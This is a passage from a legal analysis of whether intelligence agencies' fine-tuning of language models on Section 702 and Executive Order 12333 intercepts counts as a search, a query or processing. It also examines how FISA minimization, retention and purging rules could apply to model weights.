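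The government's best argument is that fine-tuning resembles the reading that the Second Circuit allowed. An analyst following a foreign target may read all of the target's mail, including what Americans wrote to him, without any new justification. Lynch objected only when officials went looking for a particular American's messages. The FISC draws a similar line under the statute. *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that in its March 2026 order, the court treated narrowing a search about a foreign target to one American's messages as a query about the American. Fine-tuning does not involve looking for a particular American's messages. If a person may read every message in the archive without a second Fourth Amendment event, it is hard to see why a program that reads them and shows them to nobody should create one.

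The FISC would probably accept this, given its view that automated processing intrudes less than human review and may even protect privacy. But it was considering machines that label and organize messages. Those results stay in the database under the usual rules, whereas a model's weights can be moved elsewhere and kept after the database is gone.

Critics can begin with the messages that no analyst would ever have read. Lynch's comparison of incidental collection to an overheard conversation works in the simple case, where someone is listening to the foreigner at the time. He became concerned about the unread messages that the agency keeps in bulk in case they prove useful. Fine-tuning uses those messages, often for a purpose unrelated to the foreigner who justified the interception. DeArcy Hall wrote that a search's original justification limits it, and that a further intrusion needs new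 approval. If an agency collected an email to learn about an arms dealer, using it to teach a model slang has little to do with the original justification.

*Davis* gives them a second argument. The search there was extracting the DNA profile, which happened before the match that incriminated Davis. A DNA profile is a short series of numbers that means almost nothing until someone compares it with another. Fine-tuning likewise turns material the government already holds into numbers that become revealing when someone uses them. The analogy is imperfect because the technicians in *Davis* profiled one identifiable man to find out whether he had committed a murder. A model's weights blend millions of messages, so the analogy fits well only where the model has memorized something like the supplier's signature.

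Critics can also turn Gleeson's remark around and argue that it would be perverse to make an agent justify looking up one American while letting an agency train a model on every American's messages without any justification. This is their strongest point, and the history of general warrants supports it. But it depends on training being the same kind of intrusion as a query. If the human-exposure theory is right that there is no intrusion on privacy until a person learns something, then the greater number of messages doesn't make training worse.

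On the reasoning so far, a court would find it easier to treat a prompt about a named American as a separate event than to treat training as one. Lynch's concerns about assembling a picture of one person and about searching on speculation apply closely to the prompt. His concern about scale applies to training. His distinction between the FBI's own files and the NSA's archive also applies to training if the NSA gives the finished model to the FBI, because the FBI would then hold something derived from the whole archive without having requested a single search of it.

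The whole-program approach would also limit the agency. The FISC relied on targeting, minimization and querying rules, but only targeting is certain to have been applied before an engineer copies raw messages into a training set. The messages have not yet been minimized, and the querying rules may not apply to training at all. To defend training as part of a reasonable program, the government would need to show what replaces those two safeguards, such as removing Americans' messages first or testing the model for memorized text. That defense is weakest for bulk collection under Executive Order 12333, which lacks the targeting safeguard as well.

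Suppose a court held that fine-tuning was a separate event. Under Lynch's opinion, the agency would have to show that the fine-tuning was reasonable, and a translation model that cannot reproduce anyone's messages might well pass. DeArcy Hall's approach would be much harder to satisfy because it presumes a warrant, which the agency could hardly get for 200,000 unread messages. The foreign intelligence exception would not obviously help, because an agency plans a training run well in advance and the stored messages will still be there next month. The government could reply that a warrant requirement would prevent training altogether, which is a stronger case for an exception than inconvenience. The objection about overworked judges is much weaker here, because an agency might run thousands of queries in a year but train only a few models, and a court could review each of those.

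A criminal defendant would still gain little from such a ruling. DeArcy Hall set aside the queries that had returned no Section 702 information, because any violation in them did not harm Hasbajrami. A training run returns nothing by itself, so a defendant would have to show that something the model later produced had contributed to the case against him. Even then, if the engineers had followed FISC-approved procedures, the court could admit the evidence on good-faith grounds, as DeArcy Hall did.

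## Is training a "query" under Section 702?

Suppose the agency in the worked example collected all 10 million messages under Section 702. The statute may restrict fine-tuning on them even if fine-tuning is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. Section 702's most detailed protections for Americans apply when an official runs a query, so they cover fine-tuning only if it counts as a query. No published opinion decides whether it does. The closest authority is a 2023 FISC ruling that let the NSA treat much of what its computers do with raw messages as "processing", which is exempt from the querying rules.

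### What counts as a query

Section 702(f) defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" the raw contents or noncontents of communications "of or concerning United States persons" that an agency collected under Section 702 and stores electronically. Noncontents are details such as who wrote to whom and when. In 2024, the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* moved this definition to a new paragraph and added restrictions on the FBI.

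The words "or concerning" could help an American whom foreigners discuss in their own emails. She has no Fourth Amendment claim over those emails, but the statutory definition covers them, so the querying rules may still protect her.

An official who runs a query must be looking for foreign intelligence (or, in some cases at the FBI, evidence of a crime), design the query to avoid returning unrelated material, and have a specific factual basis for expecting it to succeed. In the worked example, an analyst could meet this standard by pointing to a foreigner's email that names the American supplier as a source of parts, whereas mere curiosity about a neighbor would not be enough.

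Agencies must also keep a record of each U.S.-person term they use. The FBI has further duties, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2024) summarizes. Before using a U.S.-person term, an agent must write down the facts that make the query likely to succeed. Agents need prior approval to search for elected officials, journalists, or religious groups, among others, and to run many terms at once in a "batch". Since 2024, the FBI may not run a query solely to find evidence of a crime, except to deal with a threat to someone's life or safety or to meet its litigation obligations.

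These records let outsiders check what an agency has done. Judge Trenga's March 18, 2025 *Memorandum Opinion and Order* for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court cites an FBI quarterly report of 2,275 U.S.-person queries. The FBI had wrongly recorded another 261 as involving Americans, and had failed to mark 56 that did. Trenga thought the FBI's record-keeping still needed to improve, but he had figures to examine. The querying rules don't require such records for a function that isn't a query.

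### The 2023 ruling on "processing"

The NSA's computers process a message extensively before an analyst searches for it. In 2023 the agency proposed rules that separated this processing from querying, and Judge Rudolph Contreras of the FISC approved them on April 11. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the decision, the rules let the NSA process messages without meeting the requirements for a query.

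Processing includes whatever is necessary to make raw messages intelligible, as well as "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize such information". ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* gives labeling and indexing as examples and points out that an analyst often can't run a query until computers have done this work.

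Under the rules, an action is not processing if it presents information for a person to inspect, or if it produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it without anyone inspecting it. The court's example of the second was an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list. The NSA could not defend that as merely organizing information, because the algorithm uses the person's messages to produce a conclusion and then acts on it.

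The distinction between processing and querying depends on what it means to "retrieve" a message. A labeling program must open every message it labels. If that were retrieval, the NSA would need to justify a query before it could make its archive searchable. This would be circular, because the justification often depends on what the archive contains. In approving the rules, the court accepted that software can read messages without retrieving them in the statutory sense. The reason for the exemption no longer applies once information reaches a person or a machine acts on it.

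This reading is sensible for indexing and labeling, but it isn't the only one the words allow. Engineers routinely say that a program retrieves records from a database, whether or not anybody looks at them. A court that read "retrieve" that way would need another ground for exempting ordinary indexing, probably that the software isn't using a "term".

The court spent about two pages of the opinion on the Fourth Amendment, compared with fifteen on the statute. It applied the same balancing test that it uses for the whole program. Its view that automated processing might even protect privacy counted in the NSA's favor, presumably because analysts are less likely to see a message that software has labeled irrelevant. That reasoning helps the government defend training only to the extent that training resembles labeling.

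### The CIA's automated tool

In an opinion dated April 4, 2024, Trenga considered an automated tool at the CIA. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, he called it "a new capability" to help staff "review large volumes of information efficiently". He held that the tool did not perform a query and that the agency was likely to use it lawfully. The government redacted nearly everything about how the tool works.

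*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* guesses that the tool works like a search engine that uses a language model to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Documents with similar meanings get similar numbers. When someone types a question, the search engine turns it into an embedding too and finds the documents whose numbers are closest. An analyst who asked about "delayed deliveries" could find an email saying that parts were stuck in customs, even if the email contained neither word.

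On this account, the CIA's tool indexes messages as they arrive and does nothing more until an analyst runs a query. This is a guess, though it fits the unredacted fragments and ODNI's description of processing. Even if it is right, it has little bearing on training, because the tool would be using a finished model to index messages, whereas fine-tuning uses the messages to change the model. Declassifying the whole opinion could therefore still leave the legal status of training open.

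### Applying the definition of a query to training

Anyone asking whether training is a query therefore has to infer the answer from the two definitions. Much of the definition of a query fits the fine-tuning run easily. The messages are raw, the agency obtained them under Section 702, and they are in electronic storage. At least 200,000 of them are communications "of" Americans, and an unknown number of the other 9.8 million concern Americans. The dispute is over whether the run uses "terms" to "retrieve" the messages.

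Fine-tuning on the entire archive uses no search term. The engineers don't look for a name, an address or a subject, and the training program processes every message in turn. This is the government's simplest argument, and it doesn't depend on the 2023 ruling.

The argument that training is not a query becomes weaker if the engineers select which messages to use. To build a model that understands one smuggling network, they might pull every message that contains the network's code words, including an American supplier's emails. They would then have used terms to get raw messages out of storage, and the government could argue only that nothing was retrieved because nobody saw the results. Selective training is therefore more likely to be a query than training on everything, even though it uses far fewer Americans' messages, and this gives an agency a reason to train on the whole archive.

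Removing Americans' messages before training raises a similar problem. Software has to recognize the 200,000 messages to remove them, and might do that by matching Americans' names and email addresses. That is literally a use of terms, but the NSA can fairly call it processing, because the purpose is to "identify" messages and nobody reads them. Requiring a written justification for protecting Americans but not for training on their messages would be perverse.

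Treating the whole run as a query would also produce odd results. There would be no U.S.-person term to record. An engineer could easily show that 10 million messages from foreign targets contain some foreign intelligence, but could not show that the run avoided unrelated material, because it uses everything. Applied literally, the standard would forbid almost any training on a whole archive and leave no useful record. The closest existing practice is the batch query, though a batch, unlike a training run, is a list of terms that a lawyer can read. At the FBI, batch queries need a lawyer's approval, and staff ran 53 approved batches in the fall of 2022 and five in the fall of 2024.

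A court would therefore probably hold that fine-tuning on a whole archive is not a query, mainly because it involves no search term. Whether a later prompt is a query is a separate question.

### Is training "processing"?

Even if training is not a query, it may not be processing either. If it is neither, the NSA's exemption would not authorize it, and the agency would have to find authority elsewhere in its procedures.

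The first half of the exemption covers actions necessary to make raw messages intelligible. Running a translation model on a message plainly qualifies. Training that model does not by itself make any message intelligible, although the agency could argue that it has to train the tool before using it. The argument is reasonable if no existing model can handle the dialect, which was the difficulty Unit 8200 described. It is much less convincing for a model that will draft reports.

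The other half of the exemption covers machine-initiated actions to identify, curate, label or organize "such information", meaning the raw messages. An engineer's decision to start a training run doesn't by itself rule out the exemption, because somebody also decided to install the labeling software that the exemption covers. "Machine-initiated" probably separates what a system does routinely from what an analyst asks it to do, and a training run ordered for a special purpose is somewhere in between.

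Preparing the training data fits the wording well, because software that removes duplicates, discards garbled transcripts and sorts messages by language is curating and organizing them. The training itself fits much less well. An index entry leads back to a particular message, and a label stays attached to one, but fine-tuning leaves the archive no better organized than before. It uses the archive's contents to adjust billions of numbers in a separate file, and no one can trace a given number back to the email that changed it.

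On an ordinary reading, adjusting a language model's weights does not "organize" the intercepts, because the definition concerns the organization of messages and the model learns about language or the world. The government could reply that a model arranges information in some sense, since it learns which words and ideas belong together. A court inclined to defer to the NSA might accept this broader reading, particularly for a model that the agency will use only to label and index.

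If training falls within the first part of the definition, the exclusions become relevant. The training program does not present information for human inspection, because it shows no one any text. But engineers inspect information when they read samples of the data or check the model's output, so the NSA could not use the processing exemption for those steps, even if it could use it for the training.

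Whether adjusting weights is "affirmative use" depends on how broadly the phrase is read. Critics can say that the agency is using an American's email to build something new, which goes well beyond organizing the email, and that the model may now contain her phone number. That is certainly a use in everyday English. But an index is also new information that a computer produces from the messages, and the agency uses it constantly. If producing such information counted as affirmative use, the exclusion would cover most of what the court had just approved as processing.

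The court's no-fly list example suggests a narrower meaning of "affirmative use", in which a machine acts on what it has found and this affects someone outside the system. Fine-tuning alone has no such effect, so adjusting weights is probably not affirmative use, but connecting the finished model to a system that acts on its conclusions would be. A model that automatically added travelers to a watchlist would be very close to the court's example.

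The NSA might also rely on an exception in its minimization procedures. The minimization procedures of the NSA (2023) do not restrict work that is "necessary to create, test, or conduct technical maintenance" on the agency's own systems for handling Section 702 messages. A translation model could be such a system, and training is how engineers create it. The exception was presumably meant for ordinary engineering work, such as repairing a database that contains raw messages. If it covered every model that an agency trains on those messages, it would exempt some of the largest uses of the archive from the rules that protect Americans.

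The word "necessary" limits the exception. In the worked example, the agency could remove the 200,000 messages and still have 98 percent of its training data, so it would struggle to show that it needed them to learn a dialect. Because the exception appears in the minimization procedures, it also doesn't settle what counts as a query. The querying rules don't automatically exclude system testing. Of the 261 queries that the FBI wrongly marked as involving Americans, 113 were entries staff made deliberately during system updates and tests.

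### Indexes, classifiers and language models

The answer is clearest for a search index. Building one is very probably processing, because ODNI names indexing as an example of processing, and replacing a list of keywords with embeddings doesn't change the purpose, which is to help analysts find messages later. Searching the index for information about an American is a query, even if the analyst types a whole question instead of a name.

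A classifier is a closer case. When it labels messages as dangerous or harmless, it does what the definition describes. Training it is easier to defend than training a general language model, because the classifier's only purpose is to label the archive. But if the analyst who labels the training examples finds Americans' emails by searching for their names, those searches are ordinary queries. And when the finished classifier shows her a flagged email, it presents information for human inspection, so the processing exemption no longer applies. That doesn't automatically make the alert a query, because the classifier may have used a learned pattern instead of a term, in which case the alert could fall outside both sets of rules.

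The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has already dealt with a similar problem on a smaller scale. An FBI system ran standing alerts that automatically marked items, and Trenga noted that these alerts potentially involved queries. One alert, "Mark Empty Products," was supposed to help manage the workload. It sometimes marked emails that had no text but did have information in their headers, and the marking could make the FBI keep them for too long. The FBI turned that alert off in October 2024 but could not tell which existing marks had come from automated alerts. Little data was at stake, and Trenga did not think the problem serious, but it still took an investigation to examine whether labeling empty emails involved running queries.

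Training a general language model is probably not a query or, on the better reading, processing. The definitions were written for systems in which messages stay in an archive and people or programs work on them there. They don't fit a model that learns from every message and then works without the archive. The FISC could approve a separate rule for training, as it did for processing, but the government would first have to propose one or disclose the practice.

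### The FBI's "participants filter"

Agencies have an incentive to classify a new function as something other than a query. A dispute over filter tools shows what can happen when they do. According to the Brennan Center, which has long criticized the FBI's searches for Americans, Justice Department overseers learned in August 2024 of a filter in an FBI system that held Section 702 messages. A user chose a case file or a target's account and saw a list of "participants" who had been in contact with that target. The user could then select one to read that person's messages. In at least one version, the list also showed how often each participant appeared.

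The Justice Department's National Security Division investigated the software and reported in February 2025 that selecting a participant ran a new query on the raw messages, with the participant's account as the search term. To the user, this may have looked like sorting an inbox, but if the participant was American, it was a U.S.-person query. The Brennan Center says that the FBI did not count or track such queries, so the official total of 2,275 probably leaves them out.

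The FBI deactivated the filter at the Division's direction. It promised to notify the court and explain how it would comply if it turned the filter on again. The Division could not determine whether the past queries had been lawful because it lacked the historical data. Trenga recorded this in March 2025 and approved the program for another year.

Trenga's opinion also shows that automating a search doesn't exempt it from the rules. An NSA system automatically searched Section 702 messages for identifiers, such as email addresses, that the agency was already tracking under Executive Order 12333. The government treated these searches as queries and argued that they met the standard. It warned that suspending them "would significantly degrade" the agency's reporting. Trenga found the government's explanation inadequate and ordered it to provide more information. The same logic would apply to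 an AI system that chooses its own search terms, since it would still be searching with terms.

### The secret ruling of March 2026

The FISC addressed filters again on March 17, 2026, when it renewed the Section 702 program, possibly for the last time under the lapsed statute. Nextgov, citing the New York Times, reported that the court had ordered agencies to redesign their filter tools because narrowing the results of a foreign-target search to one American's messages effectively made the search a U.S.-person query. Nextgov had obtained unclassified talking points about the ruling but had not independently confirmed those details. The American Prospect (2026) quotes the Times as saying that agencies must "re-engineer the filter tools".

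VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026) summarizes a similar account that Wired gave in October. In that account, the filters had let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications or records that the law requires. Nobody outside the government can check these accounts against the opinion, and its exact reasoning matters.

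As reported, the 2026 ruling goes further than the 2025 finding. The Justice Department had distinguished the participants filter, which ran new queries, from a tool that only sorts the results of an earlier one, but the ruling may mean that some sorting is a query too. The government can fairly object that an analyst who lawfully searches for a foreign target may read everything the search returns, including an American's emails, so a filter shows her nothing she couldn't have found by scrolling. The court seems to have agreed with critics, who can answer that scrolling through thousands of emails is slow, while a filter can assemble a file on an American from a search about a foreigner in seconds.

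The government had until April 16 to appeal or correct the problem. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed person, that the Justice Department was appealing. Such appeals go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, and no decision appears to be public. The FISC had earlier faulted the FBI's 2018 querying procedures, partly because they did not properly record U.S.-person terms, and the review court affirmed on that point in 2019, as Lawfare explains. We can't infer from that record-keeping ruling whether the review court will agree that a filter is a query.

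The law requires the government to review significant FISC opinions for release, and the administration's own documents set a limit of 180 days. The deadline for the March ruling passed on September 13. In a letter reported on October 26, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law and demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by November 6. Laperruque (2026) made the same accusation in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*. EPIC requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act in October and received no response, so it sued ODNI in the federal trial court in Washington on November 24, when the opinion was still secret.

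The dispute suggests that calling a function a "filter" won't keep it from counting as a query once lawyers examine what the software does with a user's choice. By the same approach, a court would not exempt training just because an agency's engineers call it processing. It would ask whether the agency had used a term to retrieve Americans' messages, and whether someone could read or act on the result. For fine-tuning on a whole archive, the answer to both questions may be no. The filter rulings concern an analyst who singles out one person, and nobody does that during training. The rulings are a bigger legal problem for a finished model that lets an analyst start with a foreign network and then ask only about the American supplier.

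Because the FBI had not treated the filter as a query tool, the Justice Department could not reconstruct what users had done with it. An agency that decides in secret that training is exempt, and keeps no list of the messages it used, could face the same problem if the FISC later disagrees. It could switch the model off, as the FBI did with the filter, but it might not be able to tell the court whose messages the model was trained on.

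## Can retention and deletion rules be applied to a model?

If fine-tuning is neither a query nor processing, the protection that Section 702 gives the Americans in the worked example depends mostly on minimization, the rules that limit keeping and sharing information about U.S. persons. These rules apply even if nobody searches for an American. Officials wrote them for messages that staff can find, mark and delete, but a fine-tuned model was trained on all 10 million messages and has no separate entry for any of them.

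### The statutory definition

In March 2025, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court quoted FISA's requirement that procedures be "reasonably designed in light of the purpose and technique of the particular surveillance". The procedures must minimize the collection and keeping of nonpublic information about U.S. persons who have not consented, and prohibit sharing it, as far as the government's need for foreign intelligence allows. Agencies may not share information that isn't foreign intelligence in a form that identifies a U.S. person, unless the person's identity is needed to understand foreign intelligence or judge its importance. But they may keep evidence of a crime and pass it to law enforcement.

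The definition can cover what a model learns about the supplier from foreigners' emails, but it is stricter about Americans. Information about a foreigner is foreign intelligence if it "relates to" protecting the country from threats such as terrorism, while information about an American must be "necessary to" that protection. An American's holiday plans might help a model learn slang, which might help an analyst understand a terrorist. But the plans are at best loosely related to protecting the country, and no single message among 10 million is necessary to it. An agency therefore can't justify keeping a message merely because it makes good training data.

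Rules that are adequate for one kind of surveillance can be inadequate for another. In February 2025, Judge Trenga ruled on a new certification for intelligence about drug trafficking, whose targets needed no connection to a foreign power. He thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages would contain no foreign intelligence, and that many of those might concern Americans. He held that parts of the procedures were inadequate, although he had approved similar ones for other certifications. A judge could likewise find that rules written for a searchable archive are inadequate once an agency trains a model on it. The government could reply that the statute refers to the technique of the surveillance, and training doesn't change how the agency intercepted the messages.

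### Age-off, purging, masking and sharing

Each agency has its own procedures. The main texts are *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024), *Minimization Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024) and *Minimization Procedures Used by the Central Intelligence Agency* (2023). ODNI (2025) released a newer set, which the court had described as very similar to the previous year's. The rules that accompany the secret order of March 2026 could be different.

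Scheduled deletion, called age-off, usually happens after five years. The five years start when the yearly certification expires, so an agency can hold a message for almost six years after intercepting it. For most of the NSA's material, the limit applies to every message, whoever wrote it, unless the agency determines that the particular message meets its standards for keeping it longer. The FBI can keep anything that reasonably appears to be foreign intelligence with no time limit.

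Senior officials can extend the five years. The grounds differ, as a comparison with the earlier NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2023) shows:

| Agency | Who can extend the limit | Ground for extending it |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | The head of its Operations Directorate | Intelligence requirements call for keeping a category of messages longer |
| CIA | The Deputy Director for Operations or a superior | Officials reasonably believe the messages contain significant foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime |
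| FBI | A headquarters executive at assistant director level or above | Same as the CIA |

Wanting to keep good training data would not meet the CIA's or the FBI's standard. It might meet the NSA's if the agency needed examples of a particular dialect, but the Justice Department must notify the FISC of every extension, so the court would at least know about it.

Purging removes particular messages before their retention period ends. The NSA must destroy an American's message once someone can identify it as clearly irrelevant. It must also promptly destroy messages whose sender and recipients were all in the United States, unless its director makes a written exception for the individual message. If the Justice Department doubts that the agency had valid grounds for targeting someone, the NSA has ten business days to start entering the resulting messages on a Master Purge List, which limits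 their use, and 90 days to finish. If the final decision is that the targeting was improper, the agency has 30 days to destroy the messages and to revise or recall reports that use information from them. The list relies on message identifiers, which a model's weights don't contain, and the closest equivalent to recalling a report would be withdrawing the model.

Masking applies mainly when information leaves the agency. The NSA may share a report about an American if it replaces her identity with a general term, so that the information "cannot reasonably be connected with an identifiable United States person". It may share her name only if the recipient's official duties require it and at least one of nine further conditions is met, for instance that she may be a foreign agent. The CIA may keep information about an American indefinitely if staff remove her identity so that nobody can search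 for it or retrieve it. This suggests that an agency could lawfully train on old messages if it masked them first. But the model might still describe the supplier's unusual product so exactly that any reader could work out who she is.

An FBI rule requires staff to remove or mask information about Americans that doesn't meet the standard for keeping before they copy raw messages from an approved storage system to any other system. An FBI engineer who began training by moving the archive in the worked example to an ordinary training cluster would first have to remove or mask much of what the 200,000 messages contain.

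The rules also limit the sharing of raw messages. The NSA gives them to the CIA and the FBI for targets that those agencies have identified, and the FBI generally may not put them into its analytic systems unless the target is relevant to an open, full national security investigation. The NSA could bypass both limits by giving the FBI a model fine-tuned on the whole archive. The NSA may also send raw messages for translation help to foreign governments, which may not make a permanent record of anyone's information and must return or destroy the material afterward. A foreign government that trained a translation model on those messages would have trouble complying if the model memorized any of them.

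### Exceptions for building systems and training staff

The NSA might use its exception for creating, testing and maintaining systems to defend training, and the CIA and the FBI have similar exceptions. The CIA's is as broad as the NSA's, but the FBI's is narrower. FBI staff may normally copy and use raw messages only as needed to judge whether they contain foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The exception lifts that restriction for people building systems, but not the deadlines for deletion or the rules on sharing.

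Staff at all three agencies who rely on the exception must "limit the scope of their deviation" and follow every other rule "to the maximum extent practicable". So even if the exception covers fine-tuning, engineers must delete the training files on schedule, and probably remove Americans' messages before training if software can find them. It is less clear whether they must also retrain a model once its source messages have passed their retention limit, because that depends on what is practicable, including what retraining costs.

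Under the procedures, an agency may keep intercepts for only one year to check whether someone has broken into its systems. The exception for building systems has no such deadline. The missing deadline matters little for a database in which every message already has a deletion date, but it matters a good deal for a model that can reproduce messages after they are deleted from the database.

A separate exception lets new NSA and FBI employees see raw messages while they learn the rules for handling them. It covers training people, and nothing in its wording suggests that it also covers training models.

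FISA's provision on testing and training, 50 U.S.C. 1805(g), is stricter than any of these exceptions. It lets officials intercept communications without targeting anyone, to test equipment or train staff to use it. In a test, they may use the contents only to determine what the equipment can do, and must destroy them by the end of the test. In staff training, they may not keep or share the contents for any purpose, and must destroy them as soon as reasonably possible. The provision authorizes new interception, so it doesn't directly govern an archive that an agency already holds. But it shows that when Congress allowed interception for testing and training, it required officials to destroy the contents afterward. A model that had memorized some of those contents would not meet that requirement.

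### The 2024 interim guidance

For intercepts under Executive Order 12333, each agency follows guidelines that the Attorney General has approved. Many of the duties in those guidelines begin when an agency "collects" information. Under the Defense Department's manual, which covers the NSA, an agency collects information when one of its components receives it, as Feldman explains. Information doesn't count as collected if it only passes through a computer system, if an employee views it without saving or using it, or if a component stores it for another agency and can't use it for intelligence. By this definition, an agency collects nothing new when it fine-tunes a model on its own archive, because it received the messages years earlier. Buying a model raises a different problem, since the seller may have trained it on millions of Americans' personal data.

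The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (November 2024) addresses both situations. It covers foundation models, which are trained on broad data for many uses, and has separate rules for acquiring, changing and prompting a model.

An agency "acquires" a model if it hosts the model or gets access on terms that the general public doesn't have. Acquiring a model generally doesn't count as collecting its training data. That can change with the facts, particularly whether the agency has the ability, authority and intention to get the training data in its original form, including by reverse engineering. An agency that hosts a model can probably extract some of the text the model has memorized, so ability is easy to establish. Much therefore depends on intention, which outsiders can't easily check. The agency should also find out what it can about the training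 data and buy the model only if the model's value outweighs the remaining risks.

An agency that fine-tunes a model on information it has collected, or connects the model to that information for retrieval, must follow its Attorney General guidelines, including "where applicable" their rules on use, querying, retention and sharing. It needs an authorized purpose and must determine beforehand that the work complies. Agencies should not use anything obtained or derived under FISA in either way without coordinating with the Justice Department and ODNI. This guidance is the clearest official statement on training on intercepts, and it treats fine-tuning as a use that needs its own justification, whatever the legal basis for the interception. But it leaves the decision inside the executive branch. It calls for coordination, which is weaker than approval, and doesn't tell agencies to consult the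 FISC, although Section 702 may require the government to do so.

Prompts also need an authorized purpose. If someone saves or uses an answer containing information the agency doesn't already hold, the agency should presume it has collected that information. Query rules that apply to the fine-tuning data may also apply to prompts, as with a model trained on intercepts under Executive Order 12333. Agencies should explore ways to mark information about Americans in a model's output, so reviewers can trace it to the model and the activity that produced it. The guidance doesn't authorize an agency to share a model trained on its intercepts with another agency. Sharing requires separate legal consideration.

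The lawyers promised to review the guidance every six months. In 2026, Feldman reported that no revision had become public. The guidance requires agencies to follow the Biden administration's framework for AI in national security and cites an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its main restrictions come from FISA and the Attorney General guidelines, so they don't depend on either document.

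### Can these rules govern weights?

Feldman, a Yale law student, approves of the guidance on buying models but argues that the rules it applies to fine-tuning make no sense for model weights. If an agency must delete one document, it may have to retrain the whole model or throw it away. A rule against sharing more raw information than necessary can't work, since an agency can't hand over less of a model. A user might need clearance for every document in the training data, even if the model never revealed any of them. The Privacy Act, which lets people see and correct certain government records about them, would be just as hard to apply.

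Feldman doubts that the words "where applicable" solve the problem by letting agencies skip rules that don't fit. The duty to comply is mandatory, he argues, and a cautious government lawyer would read the exception narrowly. He expects agencies to buy commercial models they can't inspect, or to settle for retrieval, which may perform worse. He thinks this would spare the country a manageable privacy risk but expose it to a serious security risk.

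In the short term, he proposes a safe harbor that would exempt some models from the rules written for databases. To get the exemption, an agency would have to show that its model had not memorized protected information, have testers try hard to make it reveal such information, and filter personal details out of its answers. In the longer term, he wants the Attorney General guidelines to distinguish storing a document from learning from it, and to regulate "what the user sees".

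Feldman is right that some of the rules fit badly, and his distinction between storing and learning is useful. But he goes too far in concluding that agencies won't be able to fine-tune models until the rules change. The guidance permits fine-tuning under certain conditions, and his own example, a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned on military doctrine and other reference material, is already running on classified networks. Because that material didn't include intercepts, the example leaves open whether an agency could meet the conditions for private messages, but it shows that much useful fine-tuning never raises the problem.

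The existing rules also come closer to Feldman's distinction than he acknowledges. Under the FBI's procedures, a raw message is one in substantially the same format as when the FBI acquired it, and a regulated storage system can be any "application, program, device, or process" that retains or provides access to raw messages. That definition arguably covers a model that can recite an American's email, so the FBI would have to log who used the model and delete the email on time. It does not cover a model that has only learned how people in a region talk. Lawyers could reach much of Feldman's result by interpreting the existing rules, without new guidelines.

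The experiments on memorization mostly support Feldman's proposed test, but they also suggest that many fine-tuned models would fail it, and that differential privacy could make them pass only by greatly reducing their accuracy. Feldman cites newer research in which a different technique eliminated leaks of personal identifiers and preserved more than 99 percent of the model's usefulness. If the technique works as well on real intercepts, the safe harbor would be practical, though an agency would still have to show that its own model passes the test.

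Information that a model paraphrases is a harder problem for the safe harbor. The Brennan Center has argued that language models weaken both retention limits and masking. Suppose an analyst at another agency reads a report that calls the American supplier "USP1". Instead of formally requesting the name, she could describe the supplier's business to a model trained on the raw messages, and the model might output the name. Feldman's output filter would help if it blocks names. It would do less to enforce retention limits, because a model that passed the memorization test could still describe an unnamed American's actions years after the agency had to delete every message about that person.

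Congress also set a broader goal than regulating what the user sees. The statute requires agencies to minimize what they retain as well as what they share, partly because an agency can't later misuse information it no longer has. A filter restrains the people who use the model today, but the agency's future leaders could remove it.

### Purging one email

Suppose the NSA intercepts an email from the American supplier to a foreign target in January 2027, under the certification that expires that March. It fine-tunes a model on the archive in 2028. In August 2031, the fifth year, an analyst discovers that the target was visiting Chicago when the supplier wrote to him. That makes the email a domestic message, which the agency must promptly destroy. Staff delete it from the archive and the training files, but the agency has already trained the model on it.

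The surest remedy is to go back to the model as it was before fine-tuning and repeat the process without the email. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. The 300 million words in the example come to roughly 400 million tokens, so for a model with 8 billion weights:

operations = 6 × 8 billion × 400 million ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹

A high-end AI chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish retraining in about 13 hours. Feldman's warning about throwing away the whole model is correct for the fine-tuned version, but the agency keeps the original model, the training program and the other 9,999,999 messages. For a model trained on the 100 billion words reported for Unit 8200, the same calculation gives about 185 days on one chip, or a day on 185 chips. Testing and approving each new version may be the larger expense.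 The NSA could avoid doing that for every email by grouping the purges and retraining once a month, which would also suit the 30-day deadline for improper targeting. A reviewer can also verify retraining from a list of the messages used. It is hard to argue that retraining a model of this size is not "practicable".

Unlearning is quicker, but engineers need the email's text both to run it and to test whether it worked, so they would have to finish before destroying the email. The NSA's procedures might allow a short delay, because they don't restrict work necessary to identify information that is subject to destruction. After the email is destroyed, nobody could repeat the test, even though suppressed text can come back. Unlearning is therefore better as a stopgap until the next retraining than as proof of deletion.

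An output filter has a similar difficulty. To block the supplier's phone number, the filter must have some record of the number, which is part of what the agency was obliged to destroy. Storing only a hash wouldn't help much, because a computer can quickly hash all 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers and find the match. The agency could instead block every phone number, but that would make the model less useful to analysts who need foreigners' numbers. Either filter could serve as masking but wouldn't satisfy a duty to destroy, because the email stays in the weights if the model memorized it, and anyone with direct access to the model can switch the filter off.

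The last option is to leave the model alone, which is reasonable if tests before the deletion show that the model can't reproduce the email or reveal what the email said about the supplier. The agency could then argue that it has kept a skill and no information about her. For a translation model, the NSA has another argument. Its 2023 procedures let it keep "technical information" derived from Americans' communications for as long as it uses the information for "cryptanalysis or processing information into intelligible form". The examples given are encryption algorithms, keys and credentials, so counting weights that encode a dialect would stretch the term, but not absurdly. The argument fails for a model that answers questions about people, because that model does much more than make messages intelligible.

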